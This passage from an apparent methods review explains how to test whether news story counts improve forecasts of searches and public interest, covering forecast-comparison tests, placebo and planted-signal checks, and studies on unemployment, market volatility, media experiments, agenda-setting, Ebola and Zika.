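The researcher then moves the origin forward. A model might learn from weeks 1 to 104 and forecast week 105, then learn from weeks 1 to 105 and forecast week 106, and so on to the end of the data. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, contrast this rolling origin with a fixed one, which tests the model on a single stretch of data. They warn that a rolling origin makes leaks easier because each test week later becomes training data. They also insist on a persistence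 baseline.

If days are assigned to training and testing at random, the model can learn from days that come after the ones it has to predict. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) avoids this by forecasting from 48 origins, seven days apart. At each origin, every model forecasts the next 30 days for 38 houses, which gives 54,720 forecasts per model. Before scoring, the code checks that all the models cover the same houses, origins and days. One weakness is that every origin falls on a Sunday, so the one-day-ahead scores cover only Mondays.

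Finally, the two models should differ only in the news term. Adding news often changes other things by accident. For example, a model that uses story counts from 12 months earlier loses a year of training data, so the baseline should lose the same year. Hewamalage and colleagues describe studies that scored all models by mean absolute error but trained only the new one to minimize absolute errors. The rival models were at a disadvantage because they were trained to minimize squared errors.

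Velichko and Mahmoud tested eight pairs of search terms and pandemic indicators, which they chose before the final analysis. For each series in a pair, they compared a model that used only that series' past with one that also used the other series. Both models combined many small decision trees and were trained on the same days. Adding searches for "loss of smell" cut the root-mean-square error for reported cases by about 9.9 percent, averaged over horizons of 1 to 14 days. Adding searches for "covid test" made forecasts of the share of positive tests less accurate. The researchers repeated the comparison in 400-day windows that moved forward one day at a time, so neighboring windows share almost all their data and are not independent evidence.

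### Is the difference larger than chance?

Suppose the news model has the lower average error. The Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995, estimates whether luck could explain the difference. For each date, the analyst subtracts the news model's squared error from the baseline's. The test statistic is the average difference $\bar{d}$ divided by its standard error. As *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) gives it for forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation, the formula is

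$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left[\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right]/n}}.$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is their covariance with the differences $k$ periods earlier. These covariances matter because many of the same surprises affect the errors of forecasts made several weeks ahead in neighboring weeks. Suppose 100 two-week-ahead forecasts have an average difference of 4, a variance of 400 and a covariance of 160 between neighboring weeks. Treating the weeks as independent gives a statistic of 2.0, which is just significant. Including the covariance lowers it to 1.5, which is not significant.

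For short samples, analysts multiply the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}.$$

With 48 monthly forecasts, the small-sample correction shrinks the Diebold-Mariano test statistic by about 5 percent at a three-month horizon and 24 percent at a 12-month horizon. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that when samples are short and horizons are long, the estimated variance is often negative, so the statistic can't be computed because it requires the variance's square root.

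A matched news test has another complication, because the news model becomes the baseline when the news coefficient is zero. If the news is useless, the two models' forecasts become nearly identical as the history grows. The differences between their errors and the variance of those differences then both shrink toward zero, so the usual significance thresholds no longer apply. According to *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020), this affects every existing method that compares the errors of such nested models when the analyst refits them on a growing history.

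Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, start from the observation that a useless predictor should make forecasts slightly worse. The larger model has to estimate a coefficient whose true value is zero, and the estimate adds noise. Their test removes the expected penalty. If $\hat y_1$ is the baseline forecast and $\hat y_2$ the forecast with news, they calculate for each date

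$$f = (y-\hat y_1)^2 - \left[(y-\hat y_2)^2 - (\hat y_1-\hat y_2)^2\right]$$

and divide the average of $f$ by its standard error. A value above 1.645 is significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test.

Suppose the baseline forecast is 50 and the news forecast is 54. If the actual value is 50, the news model's squared error is 16 higher than the baseline's, but the adjusted difference is $0 - (16-16) = 0$. If the actual value is 60, the adjusted difference is $100 - (36-16) = 80$ in the news model's favor.

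Clark and West checked the method in 48 sets of simulations with useless predictors, using a threshold that should give 10 percent false positives. The adjusted test typically gave about 8 percent. The unadjusted test gave less than 1 percent, so it would miss many real effects. Clark and West have no formal proof that thresholds from the normal distribution are right and rely on simulated distributions to support them.

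Passing the Clark–West test means that the news contains information that a model with accurately estimated coefficients could use. With limited data, the news model's actual forecasts can still have larger errors than the baseline's, and a health department would then do better without the news.

A block bootstrap avoids the variance formula. The analyst draws runs of consecutive differences at random, with replacement, until they form a series as long as the original, then records the average of the new series. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the averages gives an interval for the true difference. Each run has to be long enough to preserve the dependence between neighboring dates, but longer runs leave fewer to draw from. Four years of monthly data contain only 16 non-overlapping three-month runs.

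All these methods compare two models chosen in advance. For analysts who have tried many models, the review *Forecasting* (2020) points to a "reality check" that the econometrician Halbert White published in 2000 and to a later refinement. Both compare the best model's gain with the largest gain that luck would produce among all the models tried.

### Placebo and planted signals

Even a careful test can contain a hidden data leak or be too weak to detect a real effect. Running it on signals whose effect is already known can reveal both problems.

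A placebo is a signal that should not help, such as coverage of a football club in a model of measles searches. If it improves the forecasts, the test is probably flawed. The placebo should be about as persistent and seasonal as the real signal, which rules out shuffled story counts.

Shifting the news signal in time tests whether its timing matters. An analyst can replace this week's story count with the count from two years earlier, which should contain little useful information beyond the season. Using next week's count, which no forecaster would have, gives a rough estimate of how much knowing future coverage exactly would improve the forecast. If news really leads public interest by one week, the signal should also become less predictive as the shift grows.

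Researchers tested *t0* (2026), a pretrained forecasting model, by shifting two predictors of a German price series by up to 64 hours, shuffling their hours or removing them. In a broader test, adding predictors raised the model's skill score by 6.3 points on 30 tasks where the predictors' future values were available, and by 2.7 points on 12 tasks where only past values were available, as with story counts.

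To plant a signal, the analyst adds a known effect to the target, for example by raising the search index by one point whenever the story count is one standard deviation above normal. The analyst then reruns the whole test to see whether it finds the effect. Repeating this with effects of several sizes shows the smallest one the test can detect, which is needed to interpret a result of "no improvement".

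### SignalAudit-QD

In *SignalAudit-QD*, Rafe, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) applied nearly all these checks to Google searches. They tested whether the number of published patent documents about AI improves forecasts of American interest in 20 search terms about AI, such as "facial recognition" and "self-driving car". The same test would work with news story counts as the outside signal.

The monthly training data start in 2014. Rafe and colleagues used 2018 and 2019 to choose settings, then forecast each of the 48 months from 2020 to 2023, refitting the models every month. Their main model is a ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients to keep a model with many predictors from fitting noise. The history-only version used five past values of the search index and the time of year. The other version added patent counts in eight fields of AI at four lags, and compressed these 32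 variables into two. Both versions were trained on the same months with the same penalty.

The table gives mean absolute errors in index points. The anchored models predict the change from the latest value instead of the level.

| Model | One month ahead | Three months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 2.953 | 4.402 |
| Same month last year | 5.347 | 5.475 |
| Ridge, history only | 3.150 | 4.447 |
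| Ridge, history and patents | 3.151 | 4.408 |
| Anchored ridge, history only | 2.977 | 4.492 |
| Anchored ridge, history and patents, own penalty | 2.948 | 4.486 |
| Anchored ridge, history only, same penalty as the row above | 2.943 | 4.492 |

At one month, both main ridge models did worse than persistence. Adding patents changed the error by +0.0012 points (95 percent block bootstrap interval: −0.036 to +0.039). Across the 960 forecasts (20 terms over 48 months), adding patents reduced the error in 421 cases, increased it in 431 and made no difference in 108.

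The last two rows of the table show why models should be compared using the same penalty. When Rafe and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for the anchored patent model, its error was 2.948, slightly below persistence and clearly below the history-only model's 2.977. But when they removed the patents and kept the new penalty, the error fell further, to 2.943, which shows that the improvement came from the penalty rather than the patents.

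With the original penalty, adding patents raised the anchored model's error by 0.0005 points. The interval excluded zero, but the effect is far too small to matter. Patents raised error more, by 0.25 points, in a model that forecasts from the three most similar past cases.

None of the timing checks gave a clear result. Delaying the patent data by up to 12 months made no detectable difference, and neither did using future patent counts. Patents from about two years earlier seemed to reduce the error by 0.04 points, but the interval included zero. An earlier version of this check had suggested that old patents were harmful, but it had filled the gap at the start of the shifted patent series with months from the end. When Rafe and colleagues dropped those months instead, the apparent harm disappeared.

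The researchers also downloaded the search data twice, in April and August 2026, to check whether the result depended on one Google sample. About 60 percent of the monthly values were identical, and the average difference was 0.69 points, hundreds of times larger than the measured effect of patents. Yet the second download gave almost the same effect, +0.0014 points, and the effect had the same sign for 19 of the 20 terms. The sampling noise affected both models alike, so most of it canceled when the researchers subtracted one model's error from the other's. The check does not recreate what a forecaster would have seen in 2020, when the figures would have been scaled differently.

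Rafe and colleagues planted a signal by adding a multiple of recent growth in patent publications to every search series. They tried effects of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 index points for each standard deviation of patent growth, and the test detected only the largest. The compression into two summary variables probably made the signal harder to find, because those variables are likely to keep the long rise in patenting and lose much of the month-to-month growth.

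An effect of one point could therefore have gone unnoticed. To show that patents have practically no effect, the whole interval would have to lie within a range that the researchers had declared negligible in advance. As a rough guide, they used 1 percent of the persistence error, or 0.03 points either way, and the interval extends beyond that range on both sides. If the monthly differences kept the same spread, fitting the interval inside the range would take about seven years of forecasts instead of four. The 20 terms are also not a representative sample. Rafe and colleagues took them from an earlier project with no record of how they were chosen, and eight of them were mostly zeros before 2020.

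### Unemployment: a modest gain in one recession

*Forecasting Unemployment with Google Searches* (Tuhkuri, 2016) gives an example of a signal that passes the Granger test but adds little to forecasts. To predict the American unemployment rate, Tuhkuri combined 13 search terms about unemployment benefits into one index covering January 2004 to October 2014.

The index had a same-month correlation of 0.87 with the unemployment rate, and the highest correlation, 0.92, was with the rate six months later. It passed the Granger test with a p-value below 0.001. The unemployment rate did not pass in the other direction. (GDELT's comparison, which used the single word "unemployment", had found searches trailing the rate.)

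The baseline predicted the unemployment rate from the previous month's rate and the rate a year earlier, and explained 96 percent of the variation. From January 2008, Tuhkuri refitted the baseline and the model with searches each month on the previous 48 months. For the current month, before its official rate was published, adding searches lowered the average percentage error from 4.58 to 4.38 percent. One month ahead, it fell from 7.57 to 7.01 percent. At horizons of two to five months, searches made the forecasts worse, despite the strong correlation at six months.

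Neither of these gains was statistically significant in a Diebold–Mariano test. This is weak evidence against them, because the test is too strict for nested models and the sample is short. But the gains were small, and they shrank slightly when Tuhkuri added one or two more past months to the baseline.

Most of the benefit from adding searches came during the recession of December 2007 to June 2009, when they cut the one-month-ahead error from 11.69 to 7.66 percent, a statistically significant improvement. Soon afterward, the model with searches began to underestimate unemployment. The data contain only one recession, so they can't show whether searches would help in the next one. Tuhkuri also fitted the model to the 50 states, where unemployment rose at different times. Searches remained statistically significant, but their coefficient was less than half its size in the national model.

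As a placebo, Tuhkuri replaced the index with searches for "facebook", and those searches did not improve the forecasts. News coverage seems to have added noise to the index. Searches for benefits spiked in July 2010, when Congress extended unemployment benefits, and in January 2014, when it let the extension end. The gains from search data were about 10 percent larger after Tuhkuri controlled for the two spikes.

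An earlier study by Francesco D'Amuri and Juri Marcucci reported a 40 percent improvement in forecasts two months ahead. Tuhkuri notes that they compared more than 500 models and reported the one that performed best within the estimation sample, and that the newer data cover more than three additional years.

### Market volatility: a gain that better data replaced

Volatility measures how much prices move. Several studies had found that it rises after people search more for a market, which seems plausible because worried investors look for information. Basistha, Kurov and Wolfe (2019) tested this in *Volatility Forecasting* with weekly data up to August 2015 for two stock indexes, two currencies, gold and crude oil.

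In Granger tests, search volume helped predict volatility in five of the six markets after controlling for past volatility, returns and trading volume. With implied volatility, the level of future volatility that option prices reflect, added as a control, search volume helped only for gold and oil. For the Dow Jones index, the test statistic fell from 16.1 to 1.0.

The table shows how much adding a predictor reduced the average squared error of forecasts on new data. A negative figure means the error rose.

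| Market | Searches added to past volatility | Implied volatility added to past volatility | Searches added to past and implied volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0% | 30% | 1% |
| Dow Jones | 1% | 29% | −1% |
| Euro | 4% | 37% | −1% |
| Canadian dollar | 3% | 29% | 1% |
| Gold | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| Crude oil | 9% | 15% | 7% |

Basistha and colleagues estimate that option prices already contained most of the useful information in searches. The information found only in searches explained at most about 2 percent of the variation in later volatility. Searches did contain information about future volatility, so the first reports of the link were not necessarily statistical errors. But searches added little for anyone with access to option prices.

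For measles searches, official case counts could play the role that option prices play here.

Crude oil is the exception in the table, with a 7 percent gain that is large enough to be useful. In the gold and Canadian dollar markets, adding searches to a model that included implied volatility reduced the error by only about 1 percent, but the improvement still passed a test for nested models.

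## Does news coverage drive public interest, or follow it?

A fair test can show that a count of news stories improves forecasts of public interest, but not why. The reason affects how long the improvement will last. Coverage may drive public interest, public interest may drive coverage, each may drive the other, or outside events may drive both.

Two equations make these possibilities easier to compare. Let $y_t$ be public interest in week $t$ and $x_t$ news volume, both in points above normal:

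$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + b\,x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = d\,x_t + g\,y_t + u_{t+1}.$$

The coefficient $b$ is how much this week's coverage adds to next week's interest, and $g$ is how much this week's interest adds to next week's coverage. The coefficients $a$ and $d$ describe how slowly each series fades, and $\varepsilon$ and $u$ are the parts of each series that the model doesn't predict. This is a vector autoregression, a model that predicts several series from the past values of all of them. A Granger test checks whether $b$ or $g$ is zero.

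If coverage moves the public, $b$ is positive, and the story count improves the forecast as long as readers keep reacting the same way. If editors only follow the public, $g$ is positive but $b$ is zero. Coverage and searches may then correlate strongly, but the story count does not help forecast searches.

When news coverage and public interest each raise the other, interest fades more slowly. Suppose $a = 0.7$, $d = 0.5$ and $b = g = 0.2$, and interest starts 30 points above normal while coverage is still normal. Four weeks later, interest is still about 10 points above normal, compared with 7 if the two series were unconnected. A model fitted to past searches alone would capture much of this slower decline, so adding the story count would improve its forecasts less.

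If events move both series at once, $b$ and $g$ can both be zero while the surprises rise and fall together. Coverage is then correlated with this week's searches but adds nothing to a forecast of next week's. If reporters hear of events before most readers do, the estimate of $b$ will be positive even if the stories have no effect. In that case, a health department that persuaded newspapers to print more measles stories would not increase searches.

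Coverage can also affect interest without helping much to predict it. If people search within hours of reading a story, the effect occurs in the same week as the coverage, and $b$ is zero in weekly data. If a newspaper runs ten climate stories every week, they may keep interest in climate change high, but a count that never varies doesn't help predict next week's interest. The effect may also be small. Suppose that forecasts that include coverage typically miss by 7 points, and a typical swing in coverage changes interest by 1 point. Leaving coverage out of the model raises the typical error only to $\sqrt{49+1}$, or about 7.07 points.

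### Randomly timed articles

The cleanest way to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of events is to publish stories at random times. King, Schneer and White (2017) did this in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*. They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets. Some helped only with trial runs, and 33 took part in the main experiments.

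For each experiment, the researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate. Between two and five outlets then agreed on a specific subject and each wrote roughly one article on it. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news in that area, and flipped a coin to decide which week the articles would run. In the other week, the outlets tried not to publish more than usual on the subject. Over 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, the coordinated articles raised the average number of articles in the policy area from 7.7 to 10.7 a week.

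On the first day, the number of Twitter posts about the policy area rose by 19.4 percent. The effect shrank each day and was close to zero by the sixth. Over the whole period, the articles led to 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7 percent of an average day's volume or 10.4 percent of the full week's.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Experiments were expensive, so King and colleagues kept adding them until the result was statistically significant three times in a row. In simulations this rule rarely produced a false positive, but stopping when the result looks strong tends to exaggerate the effect. They put a rough confidence interval at about zero to twice their estimate.

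The experiment did not measure searches, so it offers only indirect evidence about them. The articles drew 26,720 extra page views to the outlets' websites, which shows that more people were reading about the subject. The number of different people posting about the policy area rose by 23.9 percent on the first day, so the increase in posts did not come only from the same people posting more. Some of the new readers probably searched for more information, while others may have found all they wanted in the article. Even if every extra page view had led to a search, the effect could be invisible in Google's data. For a topic with 2 million searches a week, 26,720 more would be a rise of 1.3 percent, which is smaller than the 1.7 percent variation between repeated downloads of weekly searches for "sofa" in Germany.

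The experiment also covers only quiet weeks, small outlets and stories that could be delayed. Breaking news in a large newspaper may have a much stronger effect. King and colleagues report that discussion of water quality rose by more than 300 percent for a day after a surprise *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water. But they searched for stories of this kind, so the example doesn't show the effect of a typical *Times* story.

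For a forecaster, the variation between experiments matters as much as the average effect. On the first day, the median experiment had about 5 percent more posts in the treatment week than in the control week. In a quarter of the experiments, the treatment week had at least 16 percent fewer posts, and in another quarter it had at least 28 percent more. The extremes were a fall of 71 percent and a tenfold rise. Some of this variation comes from ordinary fluctuations in what people discuss, and some from how well the articles did.

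The articles in King and colleagues' experiments had a real effect on average, but a forecaster who adjusted for that average would have done worse in at least half of the experiments than one who ignored the articles. The average first-day difference was 0.207 on a logarithmic scale. Even if the forecaster had known the result of every coin flip, raising each treatment-week forecast by 0.207 would have reduced the error only when the actual difference was above half of that, or about 0.104. The median difference was 0.053.

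### Learning a fact without paying more attention

News can also change what people believe, which is different from how much they search or post. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, ran four experiments with Focus Online, a large German news site. In each, between 3,251 and 4,296 visitors who had agreed to take part saw a copy of the home page that looked like the usual one. The copy carried either a true story or a false one, shown as news or as sponsored content from a website the researchers had invented. When a visitor clicked or scrolled, the copy closed and three questions appeared.

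In the crime experiment, the true story reported that crime in Germany had fallen for the fifth year in a row, and the false one reported that it had risen. When the stories were presented as news, 68.5 percent of people who saw the true one answered correctly that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2 percent of those who saw the false one. That gap of 33 points shrank to 24 when the stories were presented as sponsored content. But the stories had almost no effect on how safe people felt walking alone after dark, or on their support for facial recognition in public places. Experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap had similar results, with large effects on factual knowledge and limited effects on attitudes and policy views.

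This is compatible with the Twitter results. Someone can learn from a home page that crime has fallen without searching for anything or posting about it. A burst of coverage might therefore change people's poll answers about facts but not about policy, and its effect on searches is unknown. Neither experiment included the poll question closest to public interest, which is what people consider the most important problem facing the country.

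Anand and colleagues also compared true stories with false ones, rather than a story with no story. The 33-point gap combines the effects of the true and false stories, so it does not show what one more article would do. Participants answered within moments of seeing the page, and the experiments did not test how long they remembered.

### When coverage follows searches

News outlets have a commercial reason to follow public interest, since they need readers and can see which topics attract them. Gravino, Prevedello and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing disinformation through the dynamics of supply and demand*, looked for this behaviour in nearly 7 million items from 554 Italian news sources between December 2019 and August 2020. They fitted a vector autoregression to daily news and Google searches for each of six popular terms. The best models used data from the previous two to four days.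 For four of the terms, past searches improved the prediction of news more than past news improved the prediction of searches.

They then built a model of news volume for those four terms from past news, past searches and the same day's searches. The table compares the share of variation it explained with the share explained by a model that used only the previous day's news:

| Term | Previous day's news only | Past news and searches |
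|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Regional elections | 86% | 89% |
| PlayStation | 29% | 54% |
| Pope Francis | 63% | 73% |

For the coronavirus, the previous day's news already explained nearly everything. The gains for the other terms are larger, but they do not measure forecasting ability. The model uses searches from the same day, which may be a response to that day's news. For some terms it also uses an extra day of past news, and Gravino and colleagues scored it on the same days they used to fit it.

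Part of the lead may also come from publication dates. The archive includes printed newspapers, which report an evening announcement the next day, after many people have already searched for it.

Better evidence that public interest can shape news coverage comes from sites that fact-checkers had listed as sources of disinformation. Gravino and colleagues ranked 17 subtopics of the coronavirus, such as symptoms and infections, by how often people searched for them and how often each group of outlets covered them. The search and coverage rankings had a correlation of 0.67 for the listed sites and 0.52 for all news. With only 17 subtopics, the difference could be due to chance, but the listed sites' coverage was also closer to searches on most days.

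Searches also led news more often than news led searches in a much larger comparison. *What We Read, What We Search* (Kwak, An and colleagues, 2018) measured how much attention the news media and the public in each of 193 countries paid to each of the others from March 2016 to April 2017. This gives 37,056 pairs, such as French interest in Japan. In Granger tests, news predicted searches but not the reverse in 2,594 pairs, and searches predicted news but not the reverse in 5,817. Each predicted the other in 6,698.

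These totals are probably too high, because Kwak and colleagues tried lags of 1 to 14 days for each pair and kept the best. Chance would not obviously favor either direction, so the surplus of pairs in which searches led is more informative than the totals. But the news data were incomplete, listing only each country's 100 most popular topics a day. In about 13,000 pairs, one country's media never covered the other in these data.

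### Feedback, or a run of events?

When Granger tests are positive in both directions, researchers usually infer feedback, in which coverage prompts discussion and discussion prompts more coverage. *Triggered* (de Kock and Hovy, 2026) compared daily news mentions of 50 political figures with activity on r/News, a Reddit forum for sharing and discussing news, and on two extremist forums. Its models used daily changes instead of levels and included the day of the week and total news volume.

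For the number of people posting on r/News, this meant 100 tests, one in each direction for each political figure. After a correction for the number of tests, only two were statistically significant, and both concerned George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in May 2020. Increases in coverage of Floyd predicted more people posting over the following six days, and increases in people posting predicted more coverage.

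Either feedback or the events themselves could have produced this pattern. The murder set off weeks of protests, with new developments almost every day, and journalists and Reddit users may have reacted to each one at slightly different speeds. De Kock and Hovy's results also suggest that coverage of a politician usually adds little to a forecast of how many people will join the discussion, although the tests may have missed weak links.

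Companies also speak out more on an issue when news coverage of it or searches for it peak. In *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026) collected 9,917 public positions that 836 large American companies took on nine issues, including abortion, guns and climate change, between 2008 and 2025. They identified 40 months in which news coverage of an issue peaked and 38 in which Google searches for it did. The number of corporate statements jumped in the month of the peak and then gradually fell, with no significant rise beforehand.

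Conway and colleagues conclude that firms respond to the same events that generate coverage and searches. Their method favors this conclusion because they used language models to check that each peak matched an actual event. Monthly data also cannot show whether companies spoke a week before or after the peak in coverage. A forecaster with monthly data could use a count of corporate statements to describe a current surge in interest, but not to predict it.

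### When coverage and searches diverge

Coverage and searches can concern different things even during the same event. Soufan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Media Coverage and Public Information Demand*, compared English-language news about Lebanon during the conflict of March 2026 with Google searches made inside the country. He sorted 1,894 news headlines into four categories and used one Google topic to represent each:

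| Category | Google topic | Share of news | Share of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Hezbollah | 94.9% | 36.9% |
| Economy | Lira | 0.4% | 24.6% |
| Living conditions | Rent | 3.5% | 25.8% |
| Emigration | Passport | 1.2% | 12.7% |

The size of the gap depends heavily on these choices. A headline about an airstrike that displaced families counted as conflict, not living conditions. A broader search topic than Hezbollah might have raised the conflict share of searches. The comparison also involves two audiences. Lebanese outlets supplied only 6.9 percent of the articles Soufan kept as relevant, and many people in Lebanon get their news in Arabic.

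A gap between the shares would not by itself prevent forecasting. If searches for "passport" always rose a week after conflict coverage did, the story count would help predict them, however few of the stories were about emigration. But Soufan found no clear tendency for conflict coverage and searches about the economy or emigration to rise and fall together. Conflict stories peaked in the first five days of March, while searches for the lira stayed high all month and spiked around March 23. Because the study has no data from before March, it cannot show whether the conflict had raised these searches.

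The 193-country comparison found a similar mismatch in ordinary times. In 63.2 percent of countries, the foreign country covered most in the news was not the one people searched for most. The media of 64 countries covered the United States more than any other foreign country, but in over half of these, people searched more for another country, such as Germany or Japan. News coverage and searches converged in June and July 2016, around Britain's vote to leave the European Union and the terrorist attack in Nice. Story counts may therefore track searches closely during a major international event but poorly the rest of the year.

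An event can move news coverage and public discussion in opposite directions. *SMART* (2026) reports that in the days around key political events, news coverage of the #MeToo and Black Lives Matter movements was higher than usual, while discussion of them on Reddit was lower, perhaps because the events crowded out other subjects there. A model fitted to earlier protests in which coverage and discussion rose together would have forecast more discussion.

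### Issues that people cannot observe

Agenda-setting theory holds that news coverage influences which issues people consider important. The idea became prominent through a 1972 study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues voters named as most important closely matched those the news emphasized, with a correlation of about 0.97. But the study covered only a few issues at one point in time, so it could not show whether the voters had followed the media, the media had followed the voters, or both had followed the campaign.

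In 1978 Harold Zucker argued that news coverage should affect public concern most on issues that people cannot observe directly. Anyone who buys groceries notices rising prices, so a few more or fewer stories about inflation should make little difference. Few people can see for themselves whether the country's energy supply is running short, so they depend on the news to learn of a shortage. In Zucker's comparison of television coverage with Gallup polls, coverage rose before public concern did for pollution, drug abuse and energy, but not for the cost of living, unemployment or crime.

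Experiments in the early 1980s by Shanto Iyengar, Donald Kinder and colleagues gave some support to this argument. Volunteers watched newscasts that the researchers had secretly edited to include extra stories on one subject. Extra stories about defense or pollution made viewers rate the subject as more important. Extra stories about inflation did not, but viewers already rated it near the top of the scale, leaving little room for an increase.

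The German experiments partly fit the theory. A single story changed people's beliefs about the national crime rate, which nobody can observe, but not how safe they felt in their own neighborhood. Their views on climate policy did not change either, even though most people know about climate change mainly from the news. The American Ebola searches of 2014 are a more dramatic example of interest without direct experience, since almost no one in the country had the disease.

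Other evidence contradicts the theory. In 1989, David Demers and colleagues tested it against the opposite idea, that people pay more attention to stories about problems they have experienced, and found no support for Zucker's version and some for the alternative. In the 193-country data, cases where only searches led news were more than twice as common as cases where only news led searches, even though foreign countries should be a strong case for the theory, since most people cannot see what is happening abroad. Many people have relatives abroad, plan holidays or follow foreign football, and they can now learn about events online before their own newspapers report them.

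An issue may also be visible to some people but not others. During a measles outbreak, parents in an affected district may hear about cases from their school, while parents in a state with no cases depend on the news. If Zucker was right, story counts should improve search forecasts more in states without cases, and local case counts should matter more in states that have them. A forecaster could test this by fitting separate models to the two groups of states.

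## How far ahead does news coverage give warning?

Coverage usually raises searches within hours, so today's story count helps explain today's searches but gives little warning of next week's. A forecaster who relies on a same-day correlation has to predict tomorrow's news before predicting tomorrow's searches.

### Tomorrow's searches need tomorrow's news

Suppose that a burst of measles stories adds 20 points to the search index on the day the stories appear, that each story affects searches only on that day, and that coverage halves daily. With $x_t$ as the number of stories above normal and $\beta$ as the index points per story, the burst's expected direct contribution $h$ days later is

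$$\beta\,\hat{x}_{t+h} = \beta x_t \times 0.5^h = 20 \times 0.5^h.$$

| Days ahead | Expected direct contribution | Share of news-driven variance that today's count explains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | 100% |
| 1 | 10 points | 25% |
| 3 | 2.5 points | 1.6% |
| 7 | 0.2 points | under 0.01% |

The last column assumes that new bursts arrive at random and fade at the same rate. Even in a forecast one day ahead, three-quarters of the news-driven variation comes from stories that nobody has written yet.

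Coverage can also help indirectly, by showing how much of a rise in searches is likely to fade quickly. Suppose that searches are 30 points above normal on two different Mondays. On the first, 20 of those points come from a burst of stories and 10 from slower interest that fades by a tenth each day. On the second, all 30 come from slower interest. The burst's contribution halves by Tuesday and is almost gone a week later. After the first Monday, searches are expected to be 19 points above normal on Tuesday and 5 points a week later. After the second, the expected values are 27 and 14. A model that uses only the latest search value gives the same forecast on both Mondays, but adding a story count lets it give different ones. A model with several past search values can make part of this distinction without news, because a sudden jump in searches usually fades faster than a gradual rise.

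A forecaster would also have more time if readers responded slowly.

### The Ebola scare of 2014

The American Ebola scare is useful for measuring the delay between news coverage and public interest, because almost none of the searches came from people with the disease. For the six weeks to October 31, 2014, Towers and colleagues compared daily counts of Ebola videos on the Fox News and MSNBC websites with daily tweets and searches for three phrases.

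Their model adapts the equations that epidemiologists use for infections, with news videos as the source of infection:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta V\frac{S}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta V\frac{S}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

Here $V$ is the number of videos per day and $N$ is the population. $S$ is the number of people who could still become interested, $I$ the number who are interested but have not yet searched, and $R$ the number who have searched and lost interest. The model estimates daily searches as $\gamma I$, and the average delay between seeing a video and searching is $1/\gamma$. A fuller version also let people prompt one another to search and regain lost interest, but both estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero.

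Towers and colleagues estimate that one video prompted about 22,000 searches for "Ebola" at the start (95 percent interval 17,000 to 31,000), when about 38 million people, or 12 percent of Americans, were open to searching. Their model allows each person only one search, so after the 26 million searches of those six weeks, only about a third of these people were still open to searching at the end of October. Another video would then have prompted only about 7,000 searches. A linear regression gives every video the same effect, so its estimates were generally too low early on and too high at the end.

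The table shows the estimated delays, the p-values from Granger tests of whether one day's videos help predict the next day's searches or tweets, and the share of variance that each model explained in the second half of the period.

| Series | Average delay | Granger p-value | Contagion model, second half | Linear regression, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with "Ebola" | under a day | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
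| Tweets with "Ebola" and "symptoms" | under a day | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Searches for "Ebola" | 0.7 days | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Searches for "Ebola symptoms" | 0.7 days | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Searches for "Do I have Ebola" | 3.8 days | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

With an average delay of 0.7 days, the model implies that 24 percent of the searches a video prompts are still to come after one day, and 6 percent after two days. For "Do I have Ebola", the longer delay would leave 77 percent still to come after one day and 16 percent after a week, which is useful warning. But Americans made only about 22,000 of these searches in six weeks, and the estimate of the delay is uncertain, with an interval of 1.4 to 14.3 days.

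The Granger tests are also only mildly encouraging. Three of the five pass the usual 5 percent threshold, but none passes the 1 percent threshold that a simple correction for five tests requires. In the other direction, from searches and tweets to the next day's videos, the p-values run from 0.31 to 0.93. The tests would miss a same-day effect.

Towers and colleagues fitted the model to the first three weeks and then extended it over the last three, but their second-half figures seem to depend on videos that aired in the second half. The model needs a value of $V$ for every day. They took those values from a smooth curve through the actual daily counts, and they describe no forecast of $V$. On October 10, a forecaster could not have known that two nurses in Dallas and a doctor in New York would test positive that month. The results therefore show that the link between videos and searches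 stayed fairly stable, but they don't show that anyone could have predicted the searches three weeks ahead.

Towers and colleagues compared their model only with a linear regression on news. They report no persistence forecast or autoregressive baseline, so their results don't show how much the videos improve on a forecast from past searches alone.

### When heavy coverage stops working

The Zika virus, which can cause birth defects, spread through the Americas in 2016. In *Zika Virus–Related News Coverage and Online Behavior, United States, Guatemala, and Brazil*, Southwell, Dolina and colleagues (2016) compared daily Associated Press stories with searches over the first 60 days of that year. The same-day correlation was 0.86 in the United States, 0.74 in Guatemala and 0.48 in Brazil. Because such correlations can be spurious, they also fitted an ARIMA model to the American searches. Each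 additional story was still associated with a rise of about 1.5 index points, apparently on the same day. Day-to-day persistence in both series therefore doesn't fully explain the link, but the link gives no lead time.

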